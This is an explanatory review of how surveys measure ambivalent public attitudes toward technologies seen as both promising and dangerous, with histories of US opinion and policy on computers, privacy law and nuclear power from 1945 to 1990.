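# Mixed public attitudes toward promising and dangerous technologies: how they shift and how they shape regulation

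## What a mixed attitude is and how surveys measure it

A dual-promise technology is one that people widely expect to bring both large benefits and large harms. Nuclear power, for example, can supply a great deal of electricity without burning coal, but a reactor accident can drive people from their homes for years. Genetically modified crops, embryo research, social media and artificial intelligence are other examples. The term overlaps only partly with "dual-use", which means having both civilian and military uses. Social media would be dual-promise even if it had no military use.

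Pollsters have asked the public about promising and dangerous technologies since the 1940s. Elected officials tend to respond to public opinion, as the political scientists Druckman and Leeper note in *Is Public Opinion Stable?* (2011), so what the answers mean matters for law. The answers are often hard to interpret when people both want and fear a technology.

### Four people who all answer "neither"

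Four people might all answer "neither" for different reasons when a pollster asks whether they favour or oppose building more nuclear plants. The first cares a good deal about cheap, clean power and is also frightened of a meltdown. Psychologists would call her attitude ambivalent, because she holds positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at the same time. The second is indifferent, with no strong evaluation in either direction. The third had no opinion until he was asked, and made one up to answer the question. Political scientists call his answer a nonattitude, an idea from Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on questions that politicians had fought over for years. The fourth is uncertain, because he has read one favourable article and suspects there is a lot he hasn't heard.

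Uncertainty turns into ambivalence more easily than the other two do. *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996) compares a person who knows one good thing about an object with a person who knows twenty-five. The first is less sure of her view, but she has no reason to feel torn unless she starts to worry that there is bad news she hasn't come across. For a new technology, that worry seems reasonable.

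Ambivalence in this sense means mixed feelings within one person. Writers on politics sometimes speak of "an ambivalent public" when they mean that half the country supports something and half opposes it, but *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) sets that usage aside. A country made up only of convinced supporters and opponents has no ambivalent people, and it would probably react to an accident very differently from a country where everyone has mixed feelings. Ambivalent people can still take a position. Risk-tolerant supporters, for example, see a technology as risky but still want governments to encourage it.

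Salience is a separate matter again. It means how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Someone can be deeply torn about embryo research and never once let it affect a vote, while a one-sided opponent may vote on nothing else. A poll that measures only the direction of opinion says nothing about this. (Some survey researchers also call an idea "salient" when it happens to be on a person's mind. "Accessible" is the clearer word for that.)

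### Robots and staplers

The usual poll question offers a single scale from negative to positive, or from oppose to favour, which psychologists call bipolar. In *Let’s not be indifferent about robots*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) showed that such a scale can miss differences between attitudes. They asked 45 people, nearly all students at Bielefeld University in Germany, to rate robots and staplers. In a pilot study, people had put the two words at about the same place on a bipolar scale.

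In the main experiment, robots and staplers again received similar ratings. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), robots averaged 5.89 and staplers 5.80, a difference small enough to pass a statistical test for equivalence. Participants also answered questions that pollsters normally leave out, about how far they had conflicting thoughts, indecision and mixed feelings about each object. Here robots averaged 5.70 and staplers 2.99. They also found robots much more exciting. Robots' ratings on the negative-to-positive scale were barely more spread out than staplers', so fans and opponents cancelling each other out doesn't explain the middling average well. The same people who gave robots a lukewarm score had mixed feelings about them.

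The sample was very small and young, and the participants reacted to a single word without context. Still, large surveys use the same kind of question. The 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people whether their view of robots was very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative. Stapels and Eyssel object that a respondent who was both very positive and fairly negative could not report both views.

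### The Griffin index

The remedy is to ask two questions. One asks people to consider only the good side of the thing and rate how positive they are about it; the other does the same for the bad side. Researchers then combine the positive rating P and the negative rating N into a single number. Several formulas compete for the job. A common choice is the Griffin index, which Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published in 1995:

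ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average of the two ratings, which rises as the feelings get stronger. The second is the gap between the ratings, which lowers the score when one feeling is stronger than the other. Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence*, call these two parts intensity and similarity. A person scores high only if their positive and negative feelings are both strong and about equal.

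On scales from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very), the sums come out like this:

| P | N | P − N | Griffin index | Likely state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Strongly ambivalent |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Moderately ambivalent |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Favourable, with reservations |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | One-sidedly favourable |

The third column is roughly what a bipolar question measures, and it gives both the strongly ambivalent person and the indifferent one a zero. The index separates them by three points. But someone who rates a technology (4,2) scores 1 on the index, the same as someone who feels nothing about it, so a researcher who wants to find the indifferent has to check the two original ratings. No formula can detect a nonattitude, because a person can make up two ratings as easily as one.

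A second limit is that the index measures whether a person's answers contain opposing evaluations, which doesn't establish that she feels any conflict. Priester and Petty call these objective and subjective ambivalence, or more plainly, measured and felt conflict. They report that in Thompson, Zanna and Griffin's own data the index correlated with felt conflict at 0.40, which was better than three rival formulas but still a loose fit. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, found a closer match. He gave 100 German students a description of an imaginary fellow student with four traits, of which between none and all four were bad. The Griffin scores peaked, as they should, when two traits were good and two bad, and they correlated at 0.62 with the students' own reports of mixed feelings. Even that correlation leaves more than 60% of the variation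 in felt conflict unexplained.

Circumstances explain some of the gap between felt and measured conflict. Luttrell and colleagues list several things that make people feel torn even when their mix of evaluations stays the same, including an upcoming decision and the knowledge that people they respect disagree with them. A referendum on a reactor might therefore raise felt conflict among voters whose measured conflict hasn't changed.

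### Where survey answers come from

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) doubted the assumption made so far, that people have ready-made evaluations which a good enough question can reveal. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same question twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

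Converse had attributed this instability to nonattitudes. His critics, above all Christopher Achen, argued that people had stable "true attitudes" but that vague questions made the measurements noisy. Zaller and Feldman argued instead that on most issues people hold a mix of considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other. When asked a question, a person averages only the considerations that come to mind and answers accordingly. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but those she has thought about recently are more likely to.

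In their most vivid case, a teacher told an interviewer in May 1987 that government had to spend more because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher sounded perfectly consistent within each interview.

In the simplest version of the model, a person answers from a single consideration. If 80% of her reasons favour nuclear power, she will give a favourable answer 80% of the time and matching answers in two separate interviews 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If her reasons split evenly, her answers will match 50% of the time. If an accident then fills the news and makes every reason against nuclear power twice as likely to come to mind, the evenly split person's chance of giving a favourable answer falls from 50% to 33%. For a person whose reasons are 95% favourable, it falls to about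 90%. Neither person's stock of reasons has changed, so both should drift back once news coverage fades. An accident can also teach people something new, in which case part of the swing should last. Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event because it is sudden and visible and draws public and official attention to a problem.

The wording of a poll affects answers in the same way as the news, only faster. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure was 73%, because the earlier question had made people think about fairness. On nuclear power, changes in wording have shifted answers by about 40 points. The model also predicts whose answers will change. In research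 by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, question order shifted answers by 19 points on average among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it very important, but hardly affected anyone else's answers.

In the 1987 survey that included the teacher, interviewers asked people what came to mind about three issues: job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Between 36% and 48% showed some sign of ambivalence when explaining an answer they had just given, and about 75% did when interviewers made them stop and think before answering. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), an earlier paper on the same survey, also counts against the idea that most people have no thoughts on such issues, since even the least informed usually made a relevant remark or two. But some nonattitudes remain. Among the less politically aware, 38% gave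 no opinion when the question offered that option, and only 4% did when it didn't. Many of the answers to the second version must have come from people who would have preferred to pass.

The results gave the model's central claim decent support. Among people who explained their answers right after giving them, and whose remarks over two interviews all pointed the same way, 87% to 96% repeated their answer a month later. Among those whose remarks split evenly, 50% to 59% did, which is close to chance, though this group had only seven to eleven people per question. Conflict within a single interview predicted almost nothing, so ambivalence like the teacher's shows up only when people are interviewed again.

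One prediction was that, if hasty searching makes answers unreliable, asking people to think first should make their answers more consistent. Overall it did not, and less informed people became less consistent. Zaller and Feldman partly attribute this to a flaw in their design (the missing way out), and suggest that being asked for reasons may crowd out feelings, on which less informed people rely more. The result is at least a reason not to assume that a more thoughtful poll will uncover a firmer opinion.

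### Do ambivalent people change more?

Experiments do not simply show that ambivalent attitudes are weak and changeable, partly because "change" can mean two things. Stability is whether an attitude stays the same over time when no researcher is trying to change it. Pliability is how easily a new argument or message changes it.

Armitage and Conner tested whether ambivalent attitudes are less stable and easier to change in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2000). In one study, of 346 people, ambivalence was unrelated to how stable attitudes were over time. In the other, with 344 people, hospital workers received a message in favour of low-fat diets, and those with more ambivalent attitudes to such diets moved further towards it. These results suggest that an ambivalent public's views could appear settled for years and still be easy to change through persuasion.

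Luttrell and colleagues think findings on stability have been inconsistent because earlier work ignored certainty. People can be certain of a mixed view as well as a one-sided one, for example after weighing the pros and cons and deciding that both sides have a point. Luttrell and colleagues argue that certainty makes people trust whatever comes to mind. This keeps their answers steady if the same side always comes to mind, but gives each side full weight in turn if different sides come to mind on different days. Their three earlier studies, on students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the presidential candidate Mitt Romney, fit this account. Among people with fairly one-sided views, those who were more certain changed less, while among ambivalent people, those who were more certain changed more.

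The 2020 paper tested for the same pattern among registered Florida voters (average age about 60) on abortion, a harder test because most people have presumably made up their minds about it. Interviewers asked in early 1999 and again that June whether respondents were pro-choice or pro-life. In the first interview, they also asked how mixed respondents' feelings were and whether they thought their views were "absolutely correct". Among voters at the top of the certainty scale, each extra point of mixed feeling on a five-point scale raised the odds of a changed answer by about half. Among the least certain, it made no detectable difference. The reversal found in the student studies appeared only as a faint trend that could easily be due to chance. Feeling torn, as opposed to having mixed views, did not interact with certainty, which is another reason to distinguish felt conflict from measured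 conflict.

One study complicates the evidence that ambivalent attitudes are more pliable. In *Bending without breaking*, Cavazza and Butera (2007) told Italian students who supported traffic restrictions that most students in their field thought such restrictions did nothing to reduce pollution. The more ambivalent students shifted more on traffic restrictions, as Armitage and Conner would expect. But the less ambivalent students shifted more on a related question that the message never mentioned, whether to ban diesel fuel. Cavazza and Butera suggest that ambivalent people can agree with whoever they are talking to by expressing the side of their attitude that fits, so they don't need to change the rest. If that is right, some of the persuasion measured among ambivalent people in experiments is closer to polite agreement than to a change in attitude.

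In laboratory studies, researchers also tend to choose which messages participants see. When Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let participants choose their own information, opinions formed from the first presentation of an issue persisted, although such opinions usually fade within days or weeks. So a swing in opinion about a technology may last longer than the considerations model implies if people seek out more of what they have just heard.

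Conner and colleagues note that mixed attitudes predict behaviour less well than one-sided ones in several studies. A meta-analysis that Stapels and Eyssel cite found this only among people who think they know the subject well. Among people who feel they know little, mixed attitudes predicted behaviour as well as one-sided ones. For most new technologies, this group must include most of the public.

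### Flat trends and moving people

National pollsters usually interview a fresh sample each time, so their polls show net change, or how far the total in favour has moved. Druckman and Leeper point out that this total can stay the same while individuals change their minds. If 40% of people become more supportive and 40% become less so, by similar amounts, the average doesn't move. Their example is the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001. In experiments, opinion of the law swung widely depending on whether the question mentioned terrorist plots or civil liberties, yet the Pew Research Center reported in 2011 that the public's view of it had changed little in years.

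The Florida voters show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Of the 418 who answered both times, 104 (25%) changed their answer within about five months, including 41 who switched directly between pro-choice and pro-life. But 22 of those 41 moved to pro-choice and 19 to pro-life, and the smaller shifts also offset each other. The pro-choice share was 53% in the first round and 52% in the second, and the pro-life share was 37% both times, so two ordinary polls would not have revealed the individual changes.

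Steady poll results on a technology seen as both promising and dangerous can therefore come from very different publics. People may have settled the question long ago. Or they may have reasons both for and against the technology and be hearing about as much good news as bad, in which case they would all move the same way if the balance of news changed. Druckman and Leeper expect opinion to be unstable when people with weak attitudes hear a persuasive message, and to hold if the attitudes are strong or there is no such message. Years of stable opinion therefore don't test how strong attitudes are unless people encountered persuasive challenges to them during that time.

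Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, can distinguish these publics because they show whose attitudes changed and in which direction. In Florida, however, only 60% of the first-round respondents took part in the second round. Researchers also need at least three rounds to separate lasting changes in people's attitudes from random variation in their answers.

Researchers have also used longer panels to revisit the debate between Converse and Achen over whether unstable answers come from people's opinions or from the survey questions. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney 2019) examined this with American and British panels, averaging several questions together to reduce measurement error and dividing people by whether they knew where the candidates stood. In an American panel that ran from 1972 to 1976, people who correctly placed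 the presidential candidates on all four economic issues had highly stable views, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two years. Among those who placed them correctly on none, it was 0.36. Everyone had answered the same questions, so vague wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. Across the panels, only about 20% to 40% of people held stable views on many policy issues, and most of them knew their party's position and agreed with it.

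That result matters directly for new technologies. The most common source of stable opinion is the partisan cue, a signal from party leaders about which side of an issue their supporters belong on. For much of the history of atomic power, gene technology and computing, the parties sent no clear cue.

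## Computers and atomic power, 1945 to 1973

Computers and atomic power both came out of the Second World War. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Six months later the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, an electronic computer for calculating artillery tables. Newspapers soon called such machines "electronic brains". In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the country's chief atomic official, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter".

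### Useful tools and thinking machines

In May 1963 Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, and his colleagues interviewed a national cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers. He described the results in the trade magazine *Datamation* in December 1966 and in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. People knew of the computer from newspapers and television, and few had seen one, yet many called it "amazing" or "fantastic" and were eager to learn how it worked.

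Lee asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements. Noble and O'Connor (1986) reused many of them, along with some from another study, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*. The ones about "electronic brain machines" and the "man-in-space" program still sound as if they date from 1963. Some statements in their list are hopeful, for instance that computers will free people for more imaginative work. A gloomier one is that the individual "will not count for very much anymore".

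Lee found that the answers fell into two groups that varied separately. One group treated the computer as a useful tool and the other as a machine that thinks for itself. He called them "two completely independent currents of thought and emotion". If the two are independent, people who agree with the hopeful statements are no more likely than others to reject the gloomy ones. If half the public also scores high on each, a quarter will be ambivalent, both enthusiastic and uneasy, and another quarter will be indifferent, neither enthusiastic nor uneasy. The Griffin index can distinguish the ambivalent from the indifferent.

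Lee was struck that computers excited so many people who had hardly any contact with them. He traced the unease less to the threat to jobs than to the idea that a machine could do what only a human mind had done before, which made people feel inferior. Many thought computers were always right and could solve any problem, and had little idea that programmers were involved. As a consultant to IBM, Lee had some incentive to conclude that the public's fears rested on a misunderstanding. His magazine article gives no figures for how many people were uneasy.

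Later Australian research supports the two-part picture only roughly. Noble and O'Connor put fifteen statements to users of a university library in 1984 and again found one cluster of distrust and one of acceptance. Their statistical method, varimax rotation, keeps the clusters uncorrelated by design, so the answers to particular statements are more informative about how the two attitudes relate. Agreement that computers make important decisions better than people do went with distrust and with acceptance to almost the same degree (loadings of 0.325 and 0.318, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), so the same power both attracted and alarmed people. The statement about the individual no longer counting, however, went with distrust (0.607) and against acceptance (−0.335), so the two attitudes were somewhat related.

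Noble and O'Connor describe an earlier Australian survey of students in which the largest cluster was negative and included the loss of jobs. A cluster is large when people disagree a lot about it, so this result doesn't mean that most of the students were afraid.

Lee also found less unease among college-educated people who came across computers through work or acquaintances, and almost none among those who used them directly. A psychologist who had studied about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT concluded that the anxiety was a passing phase. But Lee doubted that the pattern would last once ordinary people encountered programs that could adapt and hold a conversation.

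### The automation commission

Congress took up job loss first, though it may have been a secondary worry in Lee's interviews. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and the public in the mid-1960s, with interest groups demanding that the government act. This need not contradict Lee, because people associated the word "automation" with factories and pay, and "computer" with a rival to the human mind.

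In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published *Technology and the American Economy* in 1966. Its fourteen members included three union leaders, the economist Robert Solow and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission's job was to dispel the fear of technological unemployment, and the members did reject the most alarming version of it. They agreed that output per hour of work had grown faster since 1947, at 3.2% a year compared with 2% in the decades before, but thought demand could keep up if the government managed the economy well. They blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade on slow growth, which they thought determined how many people were out of work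 and for how long, while technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs.

The commission still recommended public jobs for people who could find no others, a minimum family income and fourteen years of free education. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in a personal introduction that nobody should think of deliberately slowing technology down. Congress never enacted the job guarantee or a general minimum income. Panic had led to the inquiry, but by the time the commission reported, the economic boom had removed much of the reason to act on its recommendations. Unemployment fell from 5.0% when Congress set up the commission to 3.8% when it reported, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

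### The National Data Center

A second worry about computers, over personal files, had more effect. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces it to a proposal that its supporters considered dull. In April 1965 a committee of social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles reported that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major sets of data, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often couldn't find out what data existed. The committee wanted one national center to preserve the data and supply results to scholars without identifying anyone.

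President Johnson's budget office liked the idea and hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, who concluded that the greatest need was to link records from different files. Researchers need such links to study, for example, how schooling affects earnings. But to link files on individuals, a computer must be able to tell which entries belong to the same person, which is also the first step in compiling a dossier. The critics had misread the planners' intentions, but they were right that the system could be used that way.

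At hearings in June and July 1966, Dunn played down privacy concerns, and none of the planners could explain how a statistical center would differ from a system for keeping files on citizens. Cornelius Gallagher, the New Jersey Democrat who led the House inquiry, accepted that they meant no harm but worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". *The New York Times* wrote of an "Orwellian nightmare", and *The Wall Street Journal* urged Congress to kill the plan. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until engineers had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

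Kraus describes a public outcry, but the evidence for one is mostly newspaper articles, many of which Gallagher himself had placed in the congressional record. Gallagher also spoke of thousands of messages from citizens. Congress's research office, the Legislative Reference Service (LRS), attributed the concern to members of Congress and experts on constitutional rights. Lee's account of what troubled people in 1963 doesn't mention privacy, whereas congressional committees were already investigating lie detectors and psychological tests before the data center came up. Most likely, a few legislators turned a vague unease about powerful machines into a specific objection, and the press spread it. People found the objection easy to believe because they were already uneasy.

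### Privacy laws, 1970 to 1974

Congress passed its first major law on personal records, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in 1970. It gave people the right to learn what credit bureaus held on them and to dispute mistakes. In 1974 Congress added a law on school records and then the Privacy Act, which covers federal agencies' records on individuals.

Experts supplied much of the content of the Privacy Act. In 1972 the health and welfare secretary, Elliot Richardson, appointed the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems. Its members included computer scientists, state legislators and managers of large data systems. Most of them probably felt no urgency at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. Their report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), proposed a code with five principles: no secret record systems, a right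 to see one's own record, a right to correct it, no new use of the data without consent, and a duty on record keepers to make the data reliable and prevent misuse.

The committee wanted this code to bind every automated system that held personal data, in business as well as government, but Congress applied the Privacy Act almost entirely to federal agencies. It passed the act in December 1974, four months after the Watergate scandal had driven President Nixon from office, when limits on government files were easy to vote for. Public opinion at the time was mixed, much as Lee had described. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) reports on a national survey that found both attitudes.

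That kind of opinion made a privacy law possible, but experts worked out the principles and Congress chose the timing and scope. Public concern continued after the laws passed. *Public Concerned About Privacy* (1979) reports a Louis Harris survey in which two out of three Americans were worried about computer data banks in business and government. Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, argue that private firms filled the gap left by the missing national center. If so, the victory of 1968 shifted some data collection to firms that the Privacy Act didn't cover.

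### One agency to promote and regulate the atom

Atomic power began as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of both weapons and reactors. A second act, in 1954, let private companies own reactors under licence. It left the AEC responsible for encouraging a nuclear industry, which it did by funding research and subsidising early plants, and for deciding whether each plant was safe enough to build and run. These duties conflicted because refusing a licence would set back the AEC's own program.

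An early case showed that the AEC tended to put its duty to promote atomic power ahead of its duty to keep it safe. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build the Fermi reactor, a novel design, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers reported that they didn't yet know enough to be confident it could run there safely. The AEC withheld their report from the public and issued a construction permit. The United Auto Workers, whose president Walter Reuther later sat on the automation commission, and other unions fought the permit in court but lost in the Supreme Court in 1961.

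Fear of a reactor disaster among companies and their insurers, rather than the public, shaped one important law of the period. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, and manufacturers didn't want to risk bankruptcy for the rest. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million more and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case property damage. Victims would have to bear any losses above the cap unless a later Congress chose to help them. The cap made private plants possible but also weakened a financial reason for caution.

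### Majorities for a plant nearby

Most Americans seem to have been content with this. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), a review of American surveys, reports that 57% would accept a nuclear plant in their area in 1971 and 25% were against one. About 18% took neither side. Some of the fuel in the Fermi reactor had melted five years earlier.

The wording may have made the industry look more popular than it was. In the version that Rankin and colleagues quote, which pollsters used after 1977, people had to suppose that a new power plant "had to be built" nearby and say whether each type would be "all right" with them. People could agree to a reactor on those terms without wanting one, because they weren't offered the option of having no plant. The 1971 question had a somewhat different format, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

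By 1980 only 28% would accept a local plant and 63% were opposed. So large a reversal suggests that the earlier support was loosely held, though it isn't proof, because new information can change firm opinions too. Alvin Weinberg, a leading figure in American reactor development, admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question we missed rather badly in the very early days". *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa 2001) quotes him as a warning to later promoters. The mistake was understandable, because while most people expressed support when asked and few cared enough to complain, the industry had little reason to investigate further.

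Support of this kind left decisions to people with a strong interest in the subject: AEC officials, scientists at the national laboratories, reactor manufacturers, electric utilities and members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Joint Committee handled nearly all atomic legislation for both the House and the Senate. Other members of Congress had no votes to win by questioning it, and much of the information was secret or highly technical. States had little say too. When Minnesota tried to set stricter limits on radioactive releases from a plant, the federal courts ruled that only the AEC could do so, with the final ruling in 1972. The group broke up later in the 1970s.

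### Why computers got rules and reactors got help

Worried outsiders had more effect on computer policy than on reactor policy, even though the government controlled reactors far more tightly on paper. Every nuclear plant needed a licence, while companies could sell computers without permission. One reason was that critics of computers had more venues, meaning institutions with the power to decide an issue. Several congressional subcommittees could hold hearings on data banks, and none of them was responsible for promoting computers. Critics of reactors had to take their case to an agency and a committee that both wanted more reactors.

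The data center was also easier to stop. It existed only in reports, its main supporters were social scientists and budget officials, and stopping it cost computer makers little. The privacy laws were narrow too, limiting what organisations could do with certain records but not restricting the computers themselves. They did not address the fear Lee had found, of a machine that could outthink people, and it is hard to see what law could have. By contrast, restraining atomic power would have required Congress to slow an industry that it was paying to create.

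Fear of the atom did change policy where people connected it with bombs. Alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fear of power plants had only local effects. In 1964 a California utility abandoned its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault, after residents had campaigned against it for years. The AEC's own staff had come to share their concern about earthquakes.

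## Nuclear power, 1973 to 1990

In 1960 Americans who favoured nuclear power mostly mentioned cheap electricity. Early in 1973 their most common reason was that it was clean. After Arab oil producers stopped shipping oil to the United States that October, supporters' most common reason became that the country needed more energy. *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978), a review of more than 100 surveys, puts average support in the national polls of the mid-1970s at about 60% and opposition at about 23%. Supporters outnumbered opponents in all 55 studies that asked for an overall opinion.

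Many of these supporters also saw dangers. In 1975 and 1976 the pollster Louis Harris asked people to name the main disadvantages of nuclear power. More than half mentioned a danger from running reactors, and only about 9% said there were no disadvantages. The undecided, about 17% of the public, held views on particular issues that lay between those of supporters and opponents.

### Yes to more plants, but not here

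Answers did change on one question during the 1970s, as fewer and fewer people said they would accept a nuclear plant near their own homes, according to Rankin and colleagues. Gallup and Harris figures fit the same pattern.

| Date | Against a local plant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 25% | Rankin and colleagues |
| June 1976 | 45% | Gallup |
| October 1978 | 56% | Harris |
| April 1979 | 60% | Gallup |
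| 1980 | 63% | Rankin and colleagues |
| June 1986 | 73% | Gallup |

The pollsters worded the question differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But in October 1978, five months before the accident at Three Mile Island, 56% already opposed a local plant and 35% supported one. CBS News and *The New York Times* repeated Harris's question shortly after the accident and got almost the same result, according to *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. The accident therefore can't explain most of the rise in local opposition.

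Over the same years, support for building more plants somewhere in the country hardly changed. Rankin and colleagues found no trend before the accident in two long series of polls, one by Harris and one by the firm Cambridge Reports. Resources points out that opposition rose in the last months before the accident, but both series fluctuated so much that a change over a few months is hard to interpret. People apparently still wanted the electricity but had become less willing to live next to a reactor.

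People responded differently to actual proposals than to hypothetical plants in opinion polls. In Matagorda County, Texas, and Columbia County, Oregon, support for a nearby plant grew as construction became more likely. Undecided people became supporters, while the share of opponents stayed the same. One possible reason is that an actual plant brings jobs and tax revenue.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died. But for several days officials disagreed in public about how dangerous the reactor was, and more than 100,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident, had opened in cinemas twelve days earlier.

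The pollster Harris regularly asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. Supporters led by 26 percentage points before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and by 1 point just after it. By August, when the accident had left the headlines, their lead had recovered to 19 points. President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, published its report in late October, and opponents briefly moved ahead in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters led again, by 12 points.

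Support's lead over opposition fell by 25 points, and nine months later it had regained 11 of them. A switch from support to opposition by 7% of the public would account for the remaining 14-point loss. Zaller and Feldman's model allows for both the recovery and the remaining loss, because an accident can revive old fears for a while and also teach people something new.

At first, the Three Mile Island accident barely changed how safe Americans thought nuclear plants were. In October 1978, 64% told Harris pollsters that the plants were very safe or somewhat safe. In the week after the accident, 67% did, and the share who called them "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30%. The accident was ambiguous. Optimists could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while pessimists thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. But existing fears about safety probably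 weighed more heavily when people decided whether they wanted more plants.

Rankin and colleagues compared average poll results from before and after the accident. In Harris's polls, opposition rose from 26% in the years before it to 42% in the two years after. Support fell by about 7 points and the undecided share by about 8, so each accounted for roughly half of the increase. In the Cambridge polls, opposition rose from 30% to 40%, and about two-thirds of the increase was matched by a fall in support. Neither series showed a trend back towards the old levels by mid-1981.

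Women accounted for much of the lasting change. Within two years of the accident, men's attitudes had almost returned to what they were before, but women's had not, and more women now opposed new plants than favoured them.

### How wording moved opposition by 40 points

Rosa describes the public after Three Mile Island as ambivalent, meaning that the polls were nearly evenly split. Other results suggest that many individuals also had mixed feelings. Only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant and build no more, and strong supporters were barely more common. About one in three people said they were undecided when a question offered that option.

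Resources compared twelve questions from after the accident that linked new plants to a statement about safety. Opposition varied by about 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the government had answered the safety questions, but only 21% to 26% would have objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

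The two figures are compatible. If at least 67% approved of the halt and at least 74% did not object to the licences, then at least 41% must have held both views, assuming the different samples had the same opinions. These people would accept nuclear power if it were made safe. Telling respondents whether that condition has been met changes what they are judging, so the 40-point difference does not show that they answered at random.

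A single figure for public support of nuclear power was a poor guide to what voters would accept. They could have tolerated a pause, stricter rules or more construction, depending on whom they believed about safety.

### The turn between the accidents

In mid-1981 supporters of new nuclear plants still led opponents by 5 to 10 points on average. By the end of the 1980s a large majority of Americans opposed new plants. Rosa, who compiled three decades of nuclear polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, wrote in a 2001 article that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 ended the public's ambivalence and "crystallized" opposition. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, his analysis shows that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, mostly in step with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect.

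The figures support the second account. Even in the years before Chernobyl, fewer than 30% of Americans favoured building new plants, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy*. Support was about as low thirteen years after the disaster, at 26% in a March 1999 poll that Rosa cites.

HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the archives of the Roper Center, reports that 62% opposed new plants after Chernobyl and calls this the first majority against them. This appears to conflict with the Cambridge polls after Three Mile Island, in which fewer than 30% were in favour and about 16% were undecided, leaving more than half opposed. Chernobyl caused a jump in opposition and may also have made opponents more certain, which these percentages don't measure. But most of the lasting change in the American figures came before Chernobyl.

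The arms build-up is a plausible cause. NATO decided in December 1979 to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. People who had thought of bombs and power plants separately may have begun to connect them. However, the evidence is mainly timing, and other things changed in the same years. Oil became cheaper and easier to get. Some half-built reactors became financial disasters, including two in Washington state whose owner defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983.

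Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that attitudes depended mainly on whether people thought they needed nuclear energy, and less on accidents. Bisconti is a polling firm that has long worked for the nuclear industry, which has an interest in that conclusion, but an independent result supports part of it. Rankin and colleagues found that the belief that nuclear power was necessary to escape dependence on Arab oil predicted people's attitudes to a plant within five miles almost as strongly as beliefs about reactor safety did. As the oil crisis faded, the strongest argument for nuclear power weakened for many people with mixed attitudes. National polls that survey different people each time can't separate this effect from that of the missiles.

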